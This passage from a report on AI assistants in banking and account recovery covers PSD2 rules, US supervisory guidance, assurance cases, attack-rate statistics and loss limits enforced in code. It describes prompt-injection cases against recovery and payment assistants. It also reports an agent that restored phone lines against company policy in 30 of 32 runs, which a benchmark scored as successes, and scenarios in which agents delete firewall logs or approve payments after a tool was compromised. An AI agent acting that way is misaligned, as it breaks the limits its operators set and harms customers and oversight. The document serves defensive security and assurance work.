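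The technical standards under PSD2 also cover account recovery. A bank that renews a customer's login details must follow the same procedures as when it issued them, and it must use strong authentication when it remotely links a customer to new login details or a new device. An email link obtained in a chat can't meet that requirement by itself. A customer who has lost every authentication factor would need another route, such as a visit to a branch.

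For an online payment, the authentication code must also be tied to the amount and the payee, and any change to either makes it invalid. If attackers had stolen a code for a €40 invoice through the flaw at Positive Security's bank, they could not have used it to send themselves €4,000. The bank must protect the payment details on the customer's screen too.

Under PSD2, banks can skip strong authentication for some payments, including many of €30 or less and those to payees on a customer's trusted list. Adding a payee to that list requires strong authentication, so an assistant that added one based only on a chat would break the rule. PSD2 does not, however, prevent a deceived customer from knowingly approving a payment.

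### What American bank examiners ask

From 2011, American bank supervisors used a document known as SR 11-7 to judge how banks managed their models. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other agencies, replaced it on 17 April 2026. The new guidance describes how banks should develop, validate and monitor models, but it excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". It also excludes simple rule-based software.

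If a lender uses a language model to read payslips and a fixed rule to make the decision, the guidance may therefore cover neither. It still covers conventional credit-scoring models, but its sections on validation and monitoring deal with whether a model performs as expected when products, customers or markets change, not whether someone can deliberately make it fail. The guidance sets no enforceable standards, although the agencies can act against unsafe practices or violations of law.

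The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, filled part of the gap on 4 November with a framework for its examiners. The framework covers generative and agentic systems under the name "Super Intelligence", the federal government's new term for AI (OCC, 2026). Its main principle is that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of failure or misuse grow. A simple program that can start payments may need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

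The OCC's AI supervisory framework addresses deliberate manipulation and identifies prompt injection and excessive permissions as risks, according to National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026). National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the framework points to least privilege, rate limits on actions, switches to stop an agent, and tests in which staff play the attacker. It also warns that a reviewer who must approve too many actions may not provide real oversight.

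The OCC suggests sorting uses into four risk tiers. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that real-time credit decisions belong in the highest tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the next. One scoring factor is whether a bank can trace an output to a reason good enough for a refusal notice.

The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists the seven factors that determine a system's tier: consequences, reversibility, customer or financial impact, autonomy, data sensitivity, explainability and the system's origin. None of them covers whether outsiders can feed text to the model. An assistant that only answers questions could therefore land in a low tier for its limited autonomy, even if, like bunq's assistant, it reads payment references from anyone who sends two cents. Meta's Rule of Two,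 which does consider untrusted input, would be a useful addition.

The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. But Reuters reported in October that the three federal agencies were asking banks what stops agents from exceeding their authority and how staff can shut them down (*Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, Khaleej Times, 2026). If a bank cannot answer, examiners may criticize it under the general duty to operate safely.

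Other supervisors have also chosen guidance over detailed rules. The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that, unlike the American model-risk guidance, cover generative AI and agents. Financial firms would be expected to keep an inventory of their AI systems, rate the importance of each use, and apply testing, human oversight and monitoring in proportion to that importance. The guidelines do not specify how well a system must resist attack.

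The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which is not specific to AI, has required EU banks since January 2025 to test the software behind their critical functions at least once a year. Institutions that supervisors select must also have testers imitate real attackers against their live systems at least every three years. If a bank's chatbot can reset logins or start payments, there is a good case for including it in those tests, even though it is not on the AI Act's high-risk list.

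## What evidence would justify deployment

Most of the rules that apply to these systems require security appropriate to the risk and leave the company to show that it has achieved this. A company can do so with an assurance case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably secure for a stated use. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which a top claim rests on smaller claims, and these rest on evidence such as specifications, test results and formal reviews.

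The top claim has to be narrow enough for someone to prove it wrong. According to *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), which deals with AI in robots and other machines, the claim should name the versions of the system and model, the tools, the operating conditions, the system's authority and the acceptable risk. A good case also lists its defeaters, which are facts that would make a claim false or its evidence worthless. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters for a sample case and openly leaves some unresolved.

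*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) gives a detailed example in which a hypothetical developer argues that safeguards stop an AI assistant from helping amateurs cause large-scale harm. Account recovery is a different problem, but much of the paper's method also applies to it.

### Four claims for a recovery assistant

Suppose a payment app sends reset links only to the address on file, and its operator wants to add an assistant to help customers who have lost access to that mailbox. The assistant may listen to the customer's story and request a change of address. Code then notifies every old contact, any of whom can cancel the change, and waits seven days before making it. After the change, the account can pay out no more than €200 in total until staff have verified the owner. The app allows at most 20 address changes a day.

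The top claim is that this version of the assistant, with these tools and limits, can cost customers at most €4,000 through each day's replacements, even if attackers deceive it. Four smaller claims support this claim.

| Claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot exceed its stated authority | A list of every function it can call, a code review, and direct calls to each function with forbidden values | Another route to the same function that skips the check |
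| A deceived model can cost at most €200 per account and €4,000 per day of replacements | Tests in which a script takes the model's place and always makes the most harmful request | A loss that the limits do not count, such as exposed private data |
| Skilled testers who adapted their attacks could not cause a larger loss | A record of their methods, hours, pay and attempts | Testers weaker than real attackers, or a test system that differs from the live one |
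| The company detects and reverses misuse within seven days | Unannounced drills on test accounts, timed from the first false request | Owners who never see the notice |

The claim about authority is the easiest to establish, because it concerns ordinary code. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, examined 456 recorded runs in which an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet served simulated customers of a telephone company. Company policy forbade restoring a line once the records showed that its contract had ended. The agent restored the line in 30 of the 32 runs where this rule applied. The benchmark still counted 22 of those 30 runs as successes, because it checked only the outcome. Huang then replayed the 30 tool calls through a gate, which is code that checks each call before it runs, and the gate blocked them all.

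Unlike a count of clean runs, which describes only those runs, a gate gives an exact guarantee, but only if every relevant call goes through it. Meta said that a separate code path did not compare the addresses. A gate can only refuse calls, not make a model notify the owner, so the function that replaces the address must also send the notice.

Permissions also tend to grow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five cyber security agencies from other countries, describes a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance systems and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker later takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's authority and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action.

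For more complicated agents, a mathematical proof may help. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and runtime checks, but whose model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is relatively secure if it has no leaks that the reference agent lacks. Dongol used proof-checking software to prove or refute this for agents with budgets, approvals and other limits. Such a proof rules out extra leaks from injection, but an agent could still pass if its plan leaks customer data even when the model ignores untrusted text.

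Loss limits have to cover the total across payments as well as each single payment, because an attacker can repeat a small payment. Aviv and colleagues likewise require verifiers to enforce cumulative limits whenever a shopping agent reuses a customer's mandate.

The time allowed for a response depends on how fast the harm occurs. Clymer and colleagues imagine a developer that promises to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. In their simulation, which used example figures, risk crossed the acceptable threshold three months after someone found a way past all the safeguards, so a month was soon enough. A thief with a working reset link needs only minutes. The payment app's seven-day wait gives it time to respond, which Meta did not have.

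Drills can overestimate how well the wait before a request takes effect protects accounts. Even if 90% of owners cancel a false request in time, attackers will look for the other 10%, such as the owners of dormant accounts like the Obama White House's.

### What 300 clean tests show

The loss limit caps the damage on a bad day, but the company also needs to know how often attackers will deceive the assistant. Suppose testers make n independent attempts to obtain a false replacement and none succeeds. If the true success rate were p, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

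p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If none of 300 test attacks succeeds, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate is about 1%. At 1,000 hostile attempts a day, a 1% rate would mean about ten successful attacks a day. The true rate may be much lower, but 300 tests are too few to show that. Lowering the bound to one successful attack a day takes about 3,000 tests with no successes, and lowering it to one a year takes about 1.1 million.

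These figures assume that the tests are independent. In Huang's example from the telephone company, the agent kept one rule in all 456 runs, which were 114 tasks repeated four times each. Counting the tasks gives a bound of 2.6%, while treating every run as independent gives 0.66%, which is too optimistic. Similarly, if the app's 300 tests were 30 attacks with ten rewordings each, the safer count would be 30, and the bound would be about 9.5%.

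Even a correctly calculated bound fails against attackers who choose inputs the testers did not sample. The formula treats each real attempt as a random draw from the same pool as the tests. Suppose one text in ten million from that pool deceives the assistant. Testers who drew 1.1 million texts would have only about a 10% chance of finding one that works. An attacker who finds one by searching could send it 1,000 times the next day and succeed every time. More tests from the same pool would hardly help, and the text that works may not be in the pool. Huang therefore counts an attack test as evidence only about the attacks it sampled, unless someone separately justifies applying it to others.

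Adaptive testers reduce this problem because they search for weaknesses as an attacker would, and such searches have broken defences that looked nearly perfect against fixed attacks. But each tester's attempts build on the last and so are not independent, which means it makes more sense to count testers than attempts. If 20 testers each work for 40 hours without success, the 95% upper bound on the share of similar people who would succeed in 40 hours is 1 − 0.05^(1/20), or about 14%. Among 100 equally skilled attackers, about 14 might succeed, and any of them could publish the method.

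Clymer and colleagues record how many hours each tester needs to get past the safeguards, then estimate how many attackers would spend that long. For a payment app, those hours can be compared with what a thief would gain. Forty hours of work is not worthwhile for a single €200 payment, but it is for a method that works on thousands of accounts.

### How a limit in code changes the expected loss

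A company can combine these quantities in one calculation:

expected loss ≤ attempts × success rate × maximum loss per success.

Attackers choose the number of attempts, and tests give only a rough estimate of the success rate. But the company can set the maximum loss if it enforces the limit in code. The table compares an assistant that can issue a €50 refund with one that can replace a recovery address, assuming 1,000 hostile attempts a day and €20,000 in each account.

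| What the assistant can do | Daily loss at a 1% success rate | Daily loss if every attempt works | The same, with at most 20 actions a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a €50 refund | €500 | €50,000 | €1,000 |
| Replace a recovery address immediately | €200,000 | €20 million | €400,000 |
| Replace an address, with payments limited to €200 | €2,000 | €200,000 | €4,000 |

To reduce the expected loss from immediate replacement to €500 a day by testing alone, the company would have to show that at most 0.0025% of attacks succeed. That would take 120,000 tests without a successful attack, and the result would still not cover attacks outside the sample. Limiting the number and size of payments takes a few lines of code, and the limits hold even if an attacker finds a text that always fools the model.

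The two assistants also differ in who bears the loss. A false refund costs the company that chose to use the assistant, while a false address can harm a customer who never spoke to it. That harm goes beyond money, because no refund can undo a thief's having read private messages. The company can add compensation to the formula but can hardly put a price on every such loss.

Limits can hurt honest customers. An attacker who uses up the 20 replacements every morning gains little money but prevents everyone else from recovering an account that day. The app could also limit each device or connection, and send customers to staff once the daily limit is reached. If the company raises the daily limit in response to complaints, it has to recalculate the loss.

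### When a change makes the evidence out of date

An assurance case applies to one configuration. Huang defines the system under test as the model and its settings, the prompt, the policy documents, the tools, the permissions and the environment, including its users. Changing any of these may change the system's behaviour. Even adding the gate to the telephone agent created a new system, so Huang could show that the gate would have refused the forbidden calls, but not what the agent would have done after a refusal.

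Changes to the app affect the four claims differently. If the company installs a newer model or rewrites the prompt, the limits in code still hold because they don't depend on the model. But the adaptive testers have to start again, and the company has to check that its alarms still detect misuse. If the company adds a tool or permission, or changes what an account contains, it has to review the whole case again. Offering loans, for example, raises the possible loss even if the assistant stays the same.

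Repeating old attacks after every update takes little effort and catches faults that return, such as Bankrbot's missing block on messages from Grok, but it doesn't replace a new search for attacks. The company should also have its supplier keep the model version fixed. Otherwise, the model could change and make the tests out of date without the company knowing.

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) points out that traditional assurance cases assume a fairly stable product whose changes people manage. Agents can change too quickly for people to update these cases by hand, so the paper recommends tracking changed assumptions and the events that invalidate evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend expanding an agent's access in stages. The payment app might begin with a limit of 20 replacements a week and raise it only if drills and monitoring show that the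 app catches false ones.

### Logs, incident reports and a fallback

To detect and reverse misuse, staff must be able to reconstruct what happened. For each request, the app should record the text given to the model, the model and prompt versions, the proposed action, the code's decision and the action that followed. Refused actions are worth recording because they may show that someone is probing the system.

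The assistant must not be able to alter these records. In another scenario from the joint guidance, a malicious insider asks a maintenance agent to install a security update and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend giving agents no write access to logs and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. A signed record like the one Bicakci proposes can prove which model processed which text, but not that the model's decision was right.

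The company should decide before launch who may switch the assistant off, who contacts affected owners, and who reports to regulators and the model's supplier. The joint guidance calls for tested procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, and for sharing information about threats with trusted partners. Sharing matters because other companies may use the same model or a similar recovery process.

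The deployer also needs outside reports of new attack methods. In the plan by Clymer and colleagues, testers keep working after launch, searching social media and black markets for new methods and buying them if necessary. Telegram users reportedly discussed the Instagram method for weeks before Meta discovered the attacks, so a team doing this kind of search might have found it sooner.

If the company depends on the assistant, managers will hesitate to switch it off. The payment app therefore needs a fallback that works without a model. A web form can send reset links to registered addresses, and trained staff can handle the remaining cases more slowly. The company should test this fallback with a realistic number of customers. It should also have testers attack it, because a thief might trigger a shutdown if the fallback were easier to deceive than the assistant. The company could also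 return to an earlier model, but only if that model resists the attack that caused the shutdown.

### What makes testers independent

A company that tests its own assistant has an incentive to find it safe. Clymer and colleagues propose hiring outside contractors with a record of breaking safeguards and paying them large sums for success. The contractors would hold no shares in the company and would have at least the resources and information of the attackers they imitate. The developer would not train the system on their attacks, except through the routine fixes it makes during live use. Otherwise, the safeguards might stop only these testers' attacks.

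Testers also need their own definition of failure. Huang trained a monitor to predict which telephone runs the benchmark would mark as failures. It caught 161 of those 231 runs but none of the 30 in which the agent restored a line against the rules. Because the monitor was trained to match the benchmark, it missed the same violations, and its agreement with the benchmark was not independent confirmation. Together, the benchmark, a rule checker, a check of the agent's reasons and the monitor flagged 407 of the 456 runs. Huang does not treat the other 49 as proof of good behaviour, since all four methods might have missed the same fault.

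For the payment app, independent testers should check whether an owner lost control of an account or money, instead of counting the company's alarms. They should also be free to publish their methods and results. A bank can't learn from a certificate marked only "passed" how long the testers tried or what they were allowed to attack.

### Keeping models out

Some people would exclude language models from decisions about access and money. Their best argument is that nobody can reliably separate instructions from data in a model, while ordinary code can already send a reset link or compare an income with a threshold. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that existing studies show the risk can be partly reduced but offer no general solution to prompt injection. A company that uses a model anyway exposes its customers to a risk they did not choose.

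Official guidance gives this position some support. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They write that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible". In January 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, was still asking for ways to measure and improve agent security (CAISI, 2026). NIST's project to adapt its SP 800-53 security controls to AI lists single agents and groups of agents among its proposed subjects, but as of 20 October, the project page offered a detailed outline only for predictive AI.

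Keeping models out does not remove the need for judgement, though. Customers who have lost access to their email still need help, and the staff who help them can also be deceived. The case for keeping models out is strongest where code can do the whole job, or where one mistake exposes an entire account.

### Bounded authority

Others would let a model take part as long as code limits what it can do. They accept that attackers will sometimes deceive the model, so a new attack doesn't refute their position. A company that can afford to lose €1,000 a day in false refunds doesn't need to prove that no text can deceive its assistant. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider such designs a valuable trade-off between usefulness and security.

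The main objection is that companies can choose the wrong limits or relax them later. Limits also cover only the harms that somebody anticipated, and small losses spread over many customers may go unnoticed. These are reasons to have outsiders check the limits and to reassess the case for deployment whenever the limits change.

The argument for bounded authority is convincing on present evidence for an assistant that can issue €50 refunds up to a daily total. It fails for an assistant that can replace a recovery address immediately, because no comparable limit applies once a thief controls the account. Delayed replacement with restricted payments is an intermediate case, which could be justified if drills showed that it also protected the owners of neglected accounts, for example by sending those accounts to staff.

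### The error rate of human staff

A third position is that a model should be allowed if it makes no more mistakes than the people it replaces. Staff at Amazon and, according to Clorox, at Cognizant have given attackers access to accounts. If a model would let in fewer thieves, rejecting it because it is imperfect leaves customers less safe and may keep honest owners locked out for longer.

Clymer and colleagues use similar logic. They estimate the risk with the assistant and subtract the risk that would exist without it, so the developer is responsible only for the difference. For account recovery, the risk without the assistant would include mistakes by human staff.

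The known incidents show that attackers can deceive staff but not how often they succeed, so the comparison lacks a baseline. Comparing error rates also leaves out the number of attempts. Suppose attackers deceive staff in 2% of calls but can make only 50 calls a day, while they deceive an assistant in 0.5% of chats but can start 1,000 a day. The assistant's error rate is a quarter of the staff's, yet it lets in five attackers a day and the staff let in one. Clymer and colleagues also acknowledge that their kind of safety case is difficult to justify when a small number of requests can cause significant harm, and an attacker may need only one request to take over an account.

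A fair comparison would have the same testers spend the same number of hours trying to get past the staff and the assistant, both of which would have the same powers over test accounts. For each, it would count the accounts the testers took over, the money they could have moved, and the legitimate owners who were turned away. A company could run this trial before launch because it already has the staff.
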